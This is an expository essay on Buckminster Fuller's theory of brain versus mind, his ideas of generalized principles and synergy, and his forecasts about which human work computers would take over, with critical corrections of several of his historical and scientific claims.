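# Buckminster Fuller on brain, mind and what computers can do

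## Fuller's sources and his basic terms

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and lecturer best known for the geodesic dome, a light, strong shell of triangles. In the last decades of his life he also taught a theory of thinking based on a distinction between the brain and the mind, which many people treat as the same thing. Fuller held that the brain stores and recalls particular experiences, and that the mind reviews these experiences and occasionally discovers a principle that holds in all of them. He drew far-reaching conclusions from this distinction, including a forecast of which human work computers would take over, and stated them in a few words that he used in his own senses.

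Fuller came to the subject from practical work. Harvard expelled him, the U.S. Navy trained him during the First World War, and in 1927 he lost his place in the construction company he had formed with his father-in-law. According to the biography at the Online Archive of California, that failure and the death of his young daughter nearly drove him to suicide. He resolved instead to develop a "design science" that would help people use the world's resources more efficiently. He designed a factory-made house first and the domes about two decades later. *The Comprehensive Man*, a talk to architecture teachers in Oregon that Fuller (1959) revised for print, most clearly shows why this work led him to the subject of thinking. In it he adopted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's worry that universities send their ablest students into narrow specialties and leave the job of combining the specialists'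 findings to people less able to understand them. Fuller wanted architects to do that job. He therefore had a practical reason to ask how people combine findings, and after 1967 he spent more time on that question than on inventing.

### The texts and their dates

Six works carry most of what he had to say about brain and mind.

- *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969) is a short book that runs from a fanciful history of specialization, with "Great Pirates" as its secret rulers, to systems theory and the nature of wealth. Fuller mentions 1969 in it as the current year.
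- *Utopia or Oblivion* (1969) is a collection of essays that grew out of his lectures of the 1960s. Some of them are older than the book. Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Articles by Fuller* has the summary lecture for the Vision '65 conference in a magazine of spring 1966 and "Geosocial Revolution" in another of September 1967.
- *Intuition* (1972) is a book in verse.
- *Synergetics* is a long treatise on geometry and thinking in numbered paragraphs, with E. J. Applewhite as co-author. The first volume came out with Macmillan in 1975, as the bibliography in Monoskop's *Buckminster Fuller* confirms, and a second followed in 1979. Its introduction, *The Wellspring of Reality*, has the most careful definitions of his terms.
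- "Man and Universe" is a talk that Fuller gave on October 8, 1973. A recording survives with a machine-made transcript, so the exact wording is sometimes doubtful.
- Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Everything I Know* is the transcript of 42 hours of lectures from the last two weeks of January 1975. A volunteer, JoAnne Ishimine, typed it from the tapes, and the institute edited it as little as possible.

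Fuller's writing is hard to read. John McHale, who edited a series of Fuller's papers, warned readers in 1965 that Fuller takes words from many fields and sets them side by side in unfamiliar ways (the warning appears in Buckminster Fuller Institute's *World Design Science Decade*, 2023). McHale thought ordinary language was too static for what Fuller wanted to describe. He may be right, but Fuller's approach also means that familiar words often have unfamiliar meanings in his work, and "metaphysical" is the worst case.

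Fuller's distinction between brain and mind seems to date from the 1960s. It is absent from *The Comprehensive Man*, although he already contrasts specialists with "integrators" there and insists that chemists discover nature's rules rather than invent them. The first trace is in *March 1965 Buckminster Fuller Lecture Notes* (Design at Southern Illinois University, 1965), a student's notes on his lectures. In them, Fuller cites a "Dr. Penfield" and remarks that the data on the brain are easier to explain if one adds "mind intellect" to a "reflexive brain". He almost certainly meant the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, since the next line is about the side of the brain that remembers names, though a bracketed query in the notes suggests the physicist Roger Penrose. The notes do not mention special cases or principles.

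Fuller distinguishes brain from mind in the first paragraph of *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, where he writes that "our brains deal exclusively with special-case experiences" and that only minds can discover the principles operating in every one of them. This is the earliest full statement of the distinction in his own words with a secure date. He may well have said it aloud before then, and one of the lectures behind *Utopia or Oblivion* could contain an older version. In the 1975 lectures, in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Everything I know*, he still speaks of the mind as something "over and above the brain".

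### Special case and generalized principle

A special case is any one experience or object, with its own time, place, size and material. In the 1973 talk, Fuller gives the example of a man he saw sitting in a certain spot on a certain day. In *The Wellspring of Reality*, he defines the brain as a physical mechanism that stores such experiences, retrieves them and stores them again.

The brain often stores special cases in packages. A rose grows, has thorns, blossoms and gives off a scent, yet the brain may keep all of that under the single word "rose". Fuller borrows this complaint from Alfred Korzybski, the founder of general semantics, a school of thought about how words mislead people. Once people have labelled the rose, they stop being curious about it and treat it as something to give a hostess. A special case can therefore contain a great deal that nobody has yet looked at, and Fuller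 thought that older people, with their large stores of experience, might find principles just by going back over what they already remember.

Fuller calls what they would find a "generalized principle", and he distinguishes the scientific sense of "generalization" from the everyday one. In literature, he notes, a generalization is a statement that covers too much too thinly to convince anyone. An example would be "People from the north are reserved", which talkative northerners don't disprove because nobody meant it strictly. In science, a generalization is "a principle that has been found to hold true in every special case", so a single genuine exception disproves it.

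His standard example is the lever. Suppose a load sits one foot from the fulcrum, the point on which the bar turns, and someone pushes down on the other side. Leaving aside the weight of the bar, the two sides balance when

effort × its distance from the fulcrum = load × its distance from the fulcrum.

When a load sits one foot from a lever's fulcrum, a push of 100 pounds on the other side balances 100 pounds at one foot, 200 at two feet and 300 at three. Fuller gives the two-to-one and three-to-one ratios in the 1973 talk. The equation is the same whether the bar is wood, steel or concrete, and whether it is the size of a pencil or a telegraph pole. The lever multiplies force but doesn't create energy, since at two feet the hand has to travel two inches for every inch the load rises.

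A real bar has other properties. A pine pole may snap under 300 pounds, and a long steel one has significant weight of its own. Those are facts about the special case, and the principle can hold for every bar only because it leaves them out.

In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller also tells a story about how people came to know this. A man walking through the woods climbs over some fallen trees and finds the trunk under his feet slowly tipping. Its far end lies beneath a third, much larger tree, which rises as the trunk tips. He gets down and tries to lift the big tree himself but cannot move it. When he climbs back onto the trunk, the big tree rises again. Fuller supposes that the man thought the trunk was magic and dragged it home as a totem. People realized only much later, after more such accidents, that any stout tree would work the same way.

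Fuller offers no evidence for this account, and there is none, but it is a useful illustration. The man in it can already lift the tree whenever he wants. He only lacks the knowledge that the effect does not depend on this particular trunk. That knowledge is what distinguishes a generalized principle from a special case.

People find a principle in special cases but can use it only by making another special case, which is roughly what a designer does. Someone who understands leverage and wants to move a rock still has to find a bar of a particular material and length. As Fuller put it in 1973, "There's no such thing as a generalized lever." In an interview with the Werner Erhard Foundation he widened this to "you can't make a generalized anything".

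Fuller applied the rule to discovery itself. Finding a principle is a particular event in a person's life, and in the 1973 talk he says the brain then recalls that event like any other special case. On this view, remembering that one learned about levers is the brain's work, though learning about them was not. This makes it hard to check what another person has grasped, since someone who recites the law of the lever may only be remembering it.

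Fuller is more careful in print than he was on stage about how sure anyone can be of a principle. In *The Wellspring of Reality*, he writes that the thoughts that discover principles are "tentative" and "suggest eternity but do not prove it". Further experience may add to the known principles, or turn up exceptions that rule out one people had long trusted. In the 1973 talk, he says instead that whatever really qualifies as a generalized principle is apparently "inherently eternal". The two statements are consistent if "eternal" describes the principle and "tentative" describes anyone's belief that they have found one. On that reading, nobody can be sure that any particular principle they have accepted is eternal.

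In the same talk, Fuller presents Newton's law of gravitation as a model generalized principle, one that explained the behavior of astronomical bodies in general. Yet astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way the law doesn't account for, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with a different theory. Fuller's strict definition allows no exceptions, so Newton's law didn't meet it. The law remains an excellent approximation, good enough for most spaceflight, but the definition excludes rules that hold nearly everywhere, and a good deal of engineering relies on such rules.

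Fuller was also impressed that no generalized principle has ever contradicted another. This is less remarkable than he thought, because it follows from the definition: two principles that each hold in every case cannot conflict. It would be a discovery about the world only if people had some other way to identify generalized principles.

### Physical, metaphysical and synergy

Fuller divides everything into the physical and the metaphysical according to whether it has weight. The physical is energy, either as matter or as radiation, and instruments can measure it. The metaphysical is weightless, and *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* gives all our thoughts and all of abstract mathematics as examples. By this test, a steel crowbar is physical and the law of the lever is metaphysical. He divides wealth the same way, into energy and know-how. *Explorations in the Geometry of Thinking*, a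 sheet of quotations from Southern Illinois University, includes a passage from *Synergetics* that expresses the division as U = MP, meaning that Universe is the metaphysical times the physical. Since M has no units, the formula is shorthand and can't be used for calculation.

Philosophers generally use "metaphysical" for whatever concerns the basic nature of reality. Fuller uses it for anything weightless, with no suggestion of the supernatural. This category is so wide that it also includes a tune, a price and the rules of chess, so we learn little about the mind from calling it metaphysical. Fuller also does not keep to the division between physical and metaphysical throughout. Late in *The Wellspring of Reality* he argues that science has found no solids and no continuous surfaces, and concludes that "all phenomena are metaphysical". Taken literally, that would mean nothing is physical,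 and there would be no contrast between a physical brain and a weightless mind. The definitions earlier in the same essay depend on that contrast, so the two-way division is the one to keep in mind.

Synergy is the behavior of a whole that nobody could predict from its parts taken separately. "There is nothing in the chemistry of a toenail that predicts" a human being, Fuller writes. His engineering example is chrome-nickel steel. He says its tensile strength, the pull it can take before it breaks, is about 350,000 pounds per square inch, which is 100,000 more than the strengths of its component metals combined. That would make the sum 250,000 and the gain 40 percent, though Fuller calls it 50 percent. The sum is also an odd baseline, because each figure is already a strength per square inch, and no engineer would expect an alloy's strength to equal the total. The example still supports the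 simpler point that an alloy can be stronger than any metal in it, which nobody would have learned by testing the pure metals separately.

The most important example for his theory of mind is the gravitational pull between the Earth and the Moon. When the distance between two bodies is halved, the attraction becomes four times as strong. According to Fuller, someone could study the Earth alone or the Moon alone indefinitely and find nothing in either mass to indicate this. Discovering it required observing the two together. Now that the law is known, an astronomer can predict the pull from the two masses and the distance, so "unpredictable" has to mean unpredictable from the parts in isolation, by someone who doesn't yet have the law. Fuller's wording, "taken separately", allows for that reading.

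Fuller often reported that fewer than one in three hundred people in his audiences knew the word "synergy", and he inferred that society did not believe in the behavior it describes. The inference is weak. Philosophers had been discussing the same idea under the name of emergence since the nineteenth century, and when he asked an honors society of chemists whether they knew the word, they all raised their hands. Unlike the chemists, he applied the idea to the great generalized principles, all of which he thought were synergetic in this sense. Each is a relationship between things, like the pull between the Earth and the Moon or the balance between effort and load, and cannot be seen in any one of them alone.

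## How Fuller tells mind from brain

In Fuller's account, the brain does more than store memories. In his 1975 lectures, which the Buckminster Fuller Institute transcribed, he says every creature with a brain uses it to combine touches, smells and sounds into images and to recall them later. Each image belongs to one occasion, and only the mind can find a principle that connects many images.

The rose that the brain stores as a single package shows how brain and mind work together. In *The Wellspring of Reality*, Fuller says that people have not yet analyzed such packages but can experience them again. Someone who goes back to the rose might wonder what the thorns do, or which other species depend on the plant. The mind might then find a connection that holds for many plants, using the roses the brain has stored. Fuller doesn't name any such connection, and says that nobody yet knows what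 a rose is.

### Intuition

Fuller used intuition to explain how the mind gets the brain's attention. In *Intuition* (1972), he urges people to use intuition as well as reason. The book also has his shortest version of the distinction between mind and brain: "Knowledge is of the brain, wisdom is of the mind." David Zwirner Books, which publishes the 2026 edition, says Fuller wrote it in 1968, so the line may be slightly older than *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, unless he added it later.

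Fuller defines intuition more fully in *Size*, a chapter of *Synergetics*. He says that intellect, his other word for mind, works instantly, while the brain lags behind. Intuition is the intellect's "insistence" that the brain notice how some of its stored experiences are related. In *The Wellspring of Reality* he compares this process to radio. The mind beams its discoveries toward the brain, which receives them only if its switches are on. He thought specialization tended to turn them off.

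For Fuller, intuition can come early or late in a discovery. In the 1975 lectures it comes first, as a hunch that something is going on among the planets, long before anyone can say what. *Discoveries of Synergetics* also describes a later kind, when someone who has just found a principle senses what it could do for people. In the same chapter Fuller writes of testing what he had "intuitively glimpsed" in mathematics, so he evidently didn't think a hunch was enough.

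Fuller's evidence that intellect is instantaneous is weak. He points out that a person can jump at once to thinking about a star thousands of light-years away, but nothing has to travel to the star. Mental operations also take time. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders showed that people react more slowly when they first have to choose between responses. Fuller could reply that Donders timed only the brain's lag, but if he attributes every delay to the brain, no measurement could count against his claim.

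### The argument in steps

Fuller never set out his case as a formal proof, but his talks and essays contain an argument with five steps:

1. The brain stores and recalls only special cases.
2. A relationship between special cases is not visible in any one of them.
3. So a different faculty, the mind, must find the relationship.
4. Generalized principles have no weight and no exceptions, so the faculty that finds them is metaphysical.
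5. No other animal shows this ability, so mind is uniquely human.

In the 1975 lectures, Fuller says that such a relationship exists "between" things and is not "of" any of them. His main example is gravitation.

### Newton and the Moon

In the 1973 talk, Fuller describes Isaac Newton noticing that however hard he throws a stone, the Earth soon pulls it down. Newton supposes that a body left alone travels in a straight line, and works out the line the Moon would follow if the Earth vanished at a chosen moment on an evening a few weeks ahead. When that moment comes, he measures how fast the Moon is falling away from the line, and the rate agrees exactly with Galileo's results for falling bodies. From this Newton derives the inverse-square law, the rule behind Fuller's Earth-and-Moon example of synergy.

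The comparison at the center of this story is sound, and the numbers are easy to check. A stone near the ground falls 4.9 meters in its first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the stone is. If the pull weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall 60 × 60 = 3,600 times less far:

4.9 m ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.4 mm.

The shape of the Moon's orbit gives the same figure without any assumption about how gravity weakens. The Moon moves about 1,023 meters along its path each second, and its orbit has a radius of about 384,400 kilometers. Over so short a stretch, a circle drops below its tangent by the square of the distance traveled, divided by twice the radius:

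(1,023 m)² ÷ (2 × 384,400,000 m) ≈ 0.0014 m, or 1.4 mm.

So the Moon does not fall at the rate Galileo measured, though Fuller says it does. He seems to have confused two square laws. Galileo found that the distance a body falls grows with the square of the *time*, which is true wherever the pull is steady. Newton's law says that the pull weakens with the square of the *distance between the bodies*. The evidence for Newton's law is that the Moon falls much less than the stone in the same time.

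There was also no special evening. Newton first made the comparison in the 1660s, using the Moon's distance and the length of its orbit in days. His figure for the size of the Earth was too small, so the match was only rough. In the *Principia* (1687) he used a better figure and showed that the Moon falls as far in a minute as a stone does in a second, which is equivalent. By his later account, he had already worked out the inverse-square relation from the motions of the planets.

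Fuller gives a shorter and better version in *Guinea Pig B*, an introduction he wrote when he was nearly 88. In it, Newton proposes the law as a hypothesis, and astronomers apply it to their observations and find that it works.

The longer version in the 1975 lectures has a more serious mistake. Fuller says that Johannes Kepler measured the wedge-shaped areas that the planets sweep out around the Sun in 21 days and found them all equal. Kepler's rule is that each planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times along its own orbit, but these areas differ a good deal from planet to planet. Kepler connected the planets with a different rule, that the square of the time a planet takes to go around the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

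| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Years per orbit | Distance cubed | Years squared | Area swept in equal time (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 1.23 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 140.6 | 140.7 | 2.28 |

This would have been a better example for Fuller, because nobody could get the rule from Jupiter's row alone.

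### Could a brain find the relationship?

The table also shows why, even if the brain holds only special cases, it doesn't follow that something else must find the relationship between them. The rows together contain Kepler's rule, though no single row does, and memories may likewise contain a relationship together that none contains alone. A physical process could find the rule by comparing the rows, trying one power after another until two columns matched. Programs that find laws in data do something similar.

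Fuller could reasonably answer that someone first had to think of comparing the planets' distances from the sun with their orbital times, and not with their color or brightness. Kepler had worked on the planets for more than twenty years before he found the rule relating the two in 1618. Fuller would say that intuition guided the choice. Perhaps it did, but calling it intuition doesn't show that the brain couldn't have made it.

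Fuller's own account of the brain makes his distinction between mind and brain harder to defend. In *Size*, he assigns comparisons of size and intensity to the brain. In Graduate Review's *Interview with R. Buckminster Fuller*, he says that the brain recalls how one thing smelled in contrast to another. But "larger than" is a relationship between two things. A melon is larger only in relation to something else, such as an apple, so by Fuller's own test the brain finds relationships that are "between" things and not "of" either one.

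The best way to repair Fuller's distinction is to say that the brain lacks generality. It can register that this melon is larger than that apple, while the mind finds rules that hold for every size. In the same chapter, Fuller gives the rule that doubling an object's length multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. Memory can't contain this rule because it doesn't contain every object.

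This argument is stronger, but it applies to minds too, since no mind has surveyed every object either. Newton had evidence about a handful of planets and moons and made a guess that covered all bodies, which other people then tested. A guess can cover every case even if the guesser has seen only a few, so we can't infer from a principle's generality what kind of thing came up with it.

In the 1975 lectures, Fuller also explains at length why people took so long to find the principle behind the planets' motions. He says they had watched the planets for thousands of years but could not calculate with Roman numerals, and that only Arabic numerals made Copernicus's work possible. This is exaggerated, since Ptolemy calculated planetary positions in the second century with Babylonian fractions. But if Fuller is even partly right, people had minds all along and still could not find the principle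 until they had a good method of calculation. He thought that method came from the abacus, a physical device.

Brain injuries provide more direct evidence on the question. In *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton, Keith Holyoak and colleagues tested a small number of patients with damage to either the front of the brain or the temporal lobes at its sides. One task was to order people by height from statements that each compared two of them. Patients with frontal damage could handle one relation at a time but did very badly when they had to combine two. Patients with temporal damage combined relations normally but did worse than the others on memory tests.

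These results support half of Fuller's theory. Remembering things and working out how they are related are different abilities, and a person can lose one and keep much of the other. But both depend on brain tissue. Fuller could say that the frontal lobes are among the switches that receive what the mind sends. The results fit that view, but they also fit the simpler view that the frontal lobes do the reasoning, and they don't require a separate transmitter.

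### Weightlessness

Fuller had a second reason to think a person is more than physical equipment. In *The Wellspring of Reality*, he compares the body to a telephone system. A complete specification of the telephones and wires would not explain the people who talk over them. He adds that a body loses no weight at the moment of death, and concludes that whatever life is, it weighs nothing.

A clock doesn't lose any weight when it stops either, because keeping time is something it does rather than one of its parts. A computer program is an even closer comparison. The same program can run on many machines, much as the law of the lever applies to many bars, and it has no weight of its own, but it still needs a physical machine to run it. So if thinking were an activity of the brain, we would expect it to be weightless too.

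A faculty also doesn't have to resemble the things it deals with. Fuller told Graduate Review that because generalized principles are eternal, people are "dealing in eternity with the mind". A pocket calculator is made of plastic and silicon, though it deals with numbers, which have no weight or date.

Fuller might reply that the calculator doesn't understand numbers, whereas the people who designed it did. That is a serious point, but it is about understanding and no longer about weight. The telephone comparison doesn't help him much either. One can meet a caller in person and find that a bad line garbled the words without affecting the caller's reasoning. But nobody has met a mind apart from its brain, and in the patients with frontal damage, the reasoning itself failed.

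The essay later concludes that "all phenomena are metaphysical", which would put the brain in the same class as the mind. This is another reason not to use weight as the test. Fuller could drop that test and keep the contrast between special case and principle. A memory is a special case because it has a time and a place, while mind, he says in *Size*, is concerned only with principles that hold "independent of size". That version is consistent, but it distinguishes two kinds of thinking and leaves open whether a brain can do both.

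### Other animals

Fuller was confident that only humans have minds. In the 1973 talk, he says that other species have tools built into their bodies for particular environments, such as a bird's wings or a fish's gills, while humans can discover principles. In *Guinea Pig B*, he writes that no known phenomenon other than humans has this ability. He also says there that animal brains react without thinking and follow whatever path looks obvious, which is why hunters can catch animals in covered pits. The pit example is weak evidence, since people fall into covered pits too.

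Experiments on animals suggest that Fuller's distinction between mind and brain is too simple. Anna Smirnova, Zoya Zorina, Tanya Obozova and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, trained two hooded crows to pick the card that matched a sample. They then showed the birds a sample card with a pair of items, such as two identical shapes, and two other cards that did not repeat those items, one with an identical pair and one with a mismatched pair. The crows chose the card whose pair had the same relationship as the sample's about three-quarters of the time, though they had not been trained on such pairs.

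*The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect* (Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang, Arnim Jenett and colleagues, 2001) reports a simpler version of this ability in honeybees. The researchers trained bees to enter a Y-shaped maze and fly to the arm whose color matched the one at the entrance. The bees then matched striped patterns, which were new to them in that task. Other bees, trained on smells, applied the rule to colors. The bees, whose brains are about the size of a grass seed, were responding to sameness, a relationship that isn't present in any one color or smell.

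A defender of Fuller can point out that these animals recognized a relationship but did not discover a law. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli reviewed a wide range of experiments and argued that animals respond to relationships they can perceive but do not reason about causes they cannot observe. The crow experiment came later and weakens part of their case, since it required the birds to match one relationship with another. Still, nobody has seen a crow work out the ratios of a lever, so a large gap remains between humans and other animals, roughly where Fuller said it was. The gap could equally come from a different kind of brain, or from language, which lets people compare far more experiences than any one person has had.

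### Descartes and the software comparison

Fuller's view resembles René Descartes's, who argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that mind and body are two different substances. But Descartes counted sensing, imagining and feeling as activities of the mind. Fuller assigns sensing, images and memory to the brain, which other animals also have, and gives the mind a much narrower role. He also argues from the history of science, while Descartes argued from what a person can and cannot doubt.

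Fuller's distinction between mind and brain shares a difficulty with Descartes's. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a mind that takes up no space could move a body. One could also ask Fuller how a weightless mind can affect a physical brain. He says that the mind "beams" its discoveries, but a radio beam carries energy, and energy is physical by his own definition.

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of a program, which different kinds of machine could run. On that view, the program does both the remembering and the discovering, and the brain is the hardware it runs on. Fuller instead assigns remembering to the brain and discovering to the mind, which he thought needs no hardware. A program does nothing until a machine runs it, but Fuller expected the mind to outlast the brain. In *Size* he predicts that when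 people are free of their bodies and senses, they will have "an eternal and instantaneous awareness".

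## What Fuller gave to computers and what he left to people

Fuller thought the brain only stores, compares and retrieves experiences, so he believed a machine could do its work. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, he calls the computer "an imitation human brain" and says it is new only in its capacity, speed, stamina and ability to run in places where a person would die. He saw all tools this way. A cup, for example, does what cupped hands do, but it can also hold a liquid too hot to touch. He traces the computer back to the written word, because writing took over part of the work of memory, and counts the dictionary among the first systems for storing and retrieving information.

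He did think the computer's effect on people's work was new. In the book's third chapter he calls the computer a "superspecialist" that can keep "picking out the pink from the blue" day and night. He predicted that it would displace man "altogether as a specialist" and force people back to comprehensivity, his word for the human capacity to understand many fields together. "Paradox of the Computer", the title of a section of *Synergetics*, would suit this prediction, since he expected a specialized machine to end human specialization.

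### From extinct birds to automation

Fuller's reasoning starts with extinction. He recalls a scientific congress in Philadelphia, about ten years earlier, where one speaker discussed human tribes that had died out and another discussed extinct species. Neither speaker, both of whom Fuller leaves unnamed, knew of the other's work, but both blamed overspecialization. Fuller also tells a story about birds.

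The birds fed on tiny sea life in coastal marshes. When the water began to recede, only the birds with long beaks could reach the food. The others starved, and the survivors bred with one another, so their beaks grew longer with each generation. By the time the marsh caught fire, their beaks were so heavy that they couldn't fly, and they died in the flames.

The general point is that small disturbances are common and large ones rare, so a species can do well for a long time by fitting itself to ordinary conditions while losing the adaptability it would need in exceptional ones. This is reasonable, and biologists count a narrow diet or habitat as a risk. But species also die out for other reasons. Hunters did much to wipe out the passenger pigeon within a few decades, though it had once numbered in the billions across eastern North America.

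Fuller applied the idea to people. He thought that by the 1930s society consisted almost entirely of specialists, and nobody understood the whole any more. In his account, each science contributed what it could to weapons, and by 1946 humanity was on its way to destroying itself. The computer appeared at that moment, and he called it "the evolutionary antibody".

Fuller's own account of tools weakens the comparison with the birds. A bird can't take off its beak, but Fuller says in the first chapter that people put on wings or artificial lungs and remove them afterwards. A society of farmers, dentists and pilots also has far more varied skills than a flock in which every bird has the same beak. Fuller had good reason to fear that nobody was combining the specialists' work, as in the case of the weapons. That is an argument for better coordination, and it applies equally if everyone keeps their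 specialty.

Fuller argues that machines sort and remember better than people do, and by 1969 computers had already proved him right about much of this. But he only assumes that sorting and remembering are what specialists do. The assumption fits the office workers whose paperwork he expected machines in a few basements to take over, leaving their buildings to become housing. It doesn't fit a physicist who spends a career on one kind of particle and discovers a law, because Fuller defines such a discovery as the work of mind, however narrow the field. He seems to use "specialist" both for people with repetitive tasks and for people with narrow subjects, and an imitation brain would displace only the first group. He probably meant that group, since he says in the same passage that man has a greater destiny than being "a simple muscle and reflex machine".

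Finally, Fuller argues that people who lose specialized work will go back to thinking about the whole. His first piece of evidence is that small children are interested in everything, which he takes as a sign that breadth is natural and that schools suppress it. His second is that biologists, chemists and physicists who met in Washington on war missions in the 1940s found that their new instruments had led them all to study the same atoms, molecules and cells. According to Fuller, they then had to invent professions such as biochemistry.

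The history is wrong, because biochemists had their own journals from about 1905. Biochemistry is also an odd example of escape from specialization, since it soon became a specialty itself. Fuller's practical proposal was more cautious than his theory. He wanted to give everyone who lost a job a lifelong fellowship for research or "just simple thinking", and he guessed that one person in 100,000 would make a breakthrough valuable enough to pay for all the rest. He thought many of the others might feel like going fishing, which he recommended as a good opportunity to think.

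### Differentiation and integration

Fuller divides labor between computers and people most clearly in *Utopia or Oblivion*. He holds that the computer has already displaced people as differentiators, who separate and sort things, but can never replace them as integrators, who put things together. He makes a similar distinction in *Operating Manual*, where he writes that "humans alone can foresee, integrate, and anticipate" the new tasks that automated machinery should do.

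He explains differentiation by comparing it to the game of Twenty Questions. One starts with everything that might contain the answer, divides it into two parts so that one of them can't contain it, throws that part away and repeats. Each division is one "bit". If every question cuts the possibilities in half, twenty of them can pick out one item from

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Fuller says that computers weed out wrong answers by the same strategy. He also saw that if the starting collection is too small, it may leave out an important variable, and then even careful sorting will lead to a wrong answer. His remedy was always to start with "universe", the biggest system there is. This may keep a planner from forgetting something known, but he defines universe as the whole of humanity's conscious and communicated experience, so it doesn't include a variable that nobody has noticed.

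The "Great Pirates", the sea captains in Fuller's account of history, illustrate integration. They found that a resource could be worthless where it lay but valuable when combined with one from across the ocean. Suppose one country has iron ore and another has coal. Listing the deposits is differentiation, and seeing that the two together could make steel is integration.

It is hard to see why a computer couldn't do this as well. Given the deposits and a list of recipes, a program could search through the combinations and find steel. Fuller's own measure of comprehension makes the difficulty worse. To comprehend a problem, he says, is to identify the relationships among its elements, and for N elements he puts their number at

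(N² − N) ÷ 2.

Ten elements have 45 pairwise relationships, and a thousand have 499,500. Listing that many by hand would be tedious, but a computer of Fuller's time could have done it easily. If comprehension only meant finding all the pairs, computers would be better at it than people.

Fuller could reply that someone still has to see which relationships matter, and why. The program finds steel because somebody gave it recipes and wanted something made. This reply fits the sentence in *Operating Manual*, which mentions foreseeing and anticipating along with integrating, and concerns what the machinery should do next. It is a narrower and better claim than saying that computers can't put things together. Fuller makes a similar point in the 1975 lectures (Buckminster Fuller Institute transcript), where he calls some computer-made moving pictures fascinating but says that they have to be designed,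 with enough continuity for people to follow them.

### The pilot

In the 1973 talk, Fuller uses an airliner to explain what people are for. The designers of a Boeing 747 fit the cockpit with instruments and with controls for responding to what they show. If the number three engine overheats, the pilot sees it and can respond from the panel. But the pilot also receives information for which there is no control. He then has to act himself, and the plane will be lost if he acts wrongly. Fuller says the pilot is guided by his knowledge of generalized principles.

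Fuller was discussing humanity's place in the universe, and his example doesn't involve computers. It still matches his division of labor, in which equipment handles the cases its designers foresaw and a person handles the rest.

Something close to it happened in July 1983, about three weeks after Fuller died. An Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in midair because of a unit conversion mistake, and Captain Robert Pearson glided it toward a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba. He was coming in too high, so he turned the rudder one way and banked the other, which made the plane slip sideways and lose height quickly. This maneuver is common among glider pilots but almost never used by airline pilots. Everyone on board survived.

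Pearson flew gliders himself, so in Fuller's terms some of this was memory, which is brain work. He added the judgment that a glider maneuver would work in an airliner, because the same aerodynamics applies to both. This judgment is very much what Fuller meant by acting from principle.

The example is less useful for showing what machines can't do. An autopilot also flies in accordance with aerodynamics, because engineers built the relevant rules into it. Once someone has described an emergency, engineers can often add a control or a program to handle it. The division of work between equipment and pilot therefore changes over time, with people handling whatever nobody has foreseen.

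Fuller thought intuition helps with the unforeseen. A pilot, for example, may notice a strange vibration that the plane's designer never built a gauge to measure. In lectures transcribed by the Buckminster Fuller Institute, Fuller calls intuition a "twilight zone" between the subconscious and the conscious, and describes being busy looking one way when something makes him look to the side. He suggests that it may be a sound, or a pattern he has met before. But recognizing a familiar pattern sounds like the brain's job, and so, by his own account, like something an imitation brain could take over.

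### Computers as impartial judges

One passage in *Operating Manual* is hard to reconcile with the division described so far, in which computers sort and people decide what the sorting is for. Fuller writes that no government, religion or business leads the world any longer, and that the old religions and newer ideologies have too much property at stake to be unbiased. He thinks a new "metaphysical initiative of unbiased integrity" could unify the world, and that it would probably come from "the utterly impersonal problem solutions of the computers". He adds that political, scientific and religious leaders could yield to the computers' superhuman powers of calculation, and to nothing else, without losing face.

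By Fuller's own definitions, a computer shouldn't be able to supply a metaphysical initiative. Later in the book he writes that the brain deals exclusively with the physical and the mind exclusively with the metaphysical, and that the computer imitates the brain.

The remark about saving face suggests a way to resolve this. Two countries that disagree about a border may accept a surveyor's measurement when neither would accept the other's. The surveyor only has to apply geometry impartially, not discover it. If Fuller wanted computers for the same reason, they would calculate using known principles, and the mind's work of discovering those principles would stay with people.

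His plans for the World Game support this reading. In this alternative to military war games, players looked for ways to use the planet's resources so that everyone could live well. According to Mother Earth News, Fuller's search produced about 200 generalized principles, many from the work of scientists and others from his own, and many of them were basic to the game. *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth* (Anker, 2007) describes the $22 million center that Fuller proposed for the game at Southern Illinois University in 1969. Computers would display world data by switching light bulbs on and off across a 400-foot dome. Fuller told the university's president that the center would be a "World Brain" and would free the "mind from occupations of brain slavery".

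The university built something much smaller, and in practice the game didn't depend on computers, because students did most of the integrating. According to Anker, Fuller lectured for a day or so, and then groups of students each took a resource such as oil, traced its history and projected its future use under different assumptions about inventions. After some weeks they presented their results with markers on large maps.

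Fuller nevertheless said that the World Game had "demonstrated beyond question" that Thomas Malthus was wrong to think population must outgrow the food supply. In the 1973 talk, he went further and said that existing resources and knowledge could, by 1985, give all of humanity a higher standard of living than anyone had ever known.

A better-known study, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), had just reached a much gloomier result. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working for a group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model of the world and found that continued growth would probably end in collapse within a century. In the same talk, Fuller objected that they had treated metals as something people use up, when industry melts them down and reuses them. He said the steel in an early Locomobile makes two Cadillacs, a Cadillac makes two Chevrolets, and a Chevrolet makes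 two Japanese cars.

This was unfair to the researchers, who had run the model with extensive recycling and found that pollution or food shortages stopped growth instead. Whoever was right, Fuller had been given a computer's impersonal solution to a problem, and he questioned its assumptions rather than acquiesce. Any political leader with something to lose would do the same, so a calculation can settle a dispute only among people who already agree on what should go into it.

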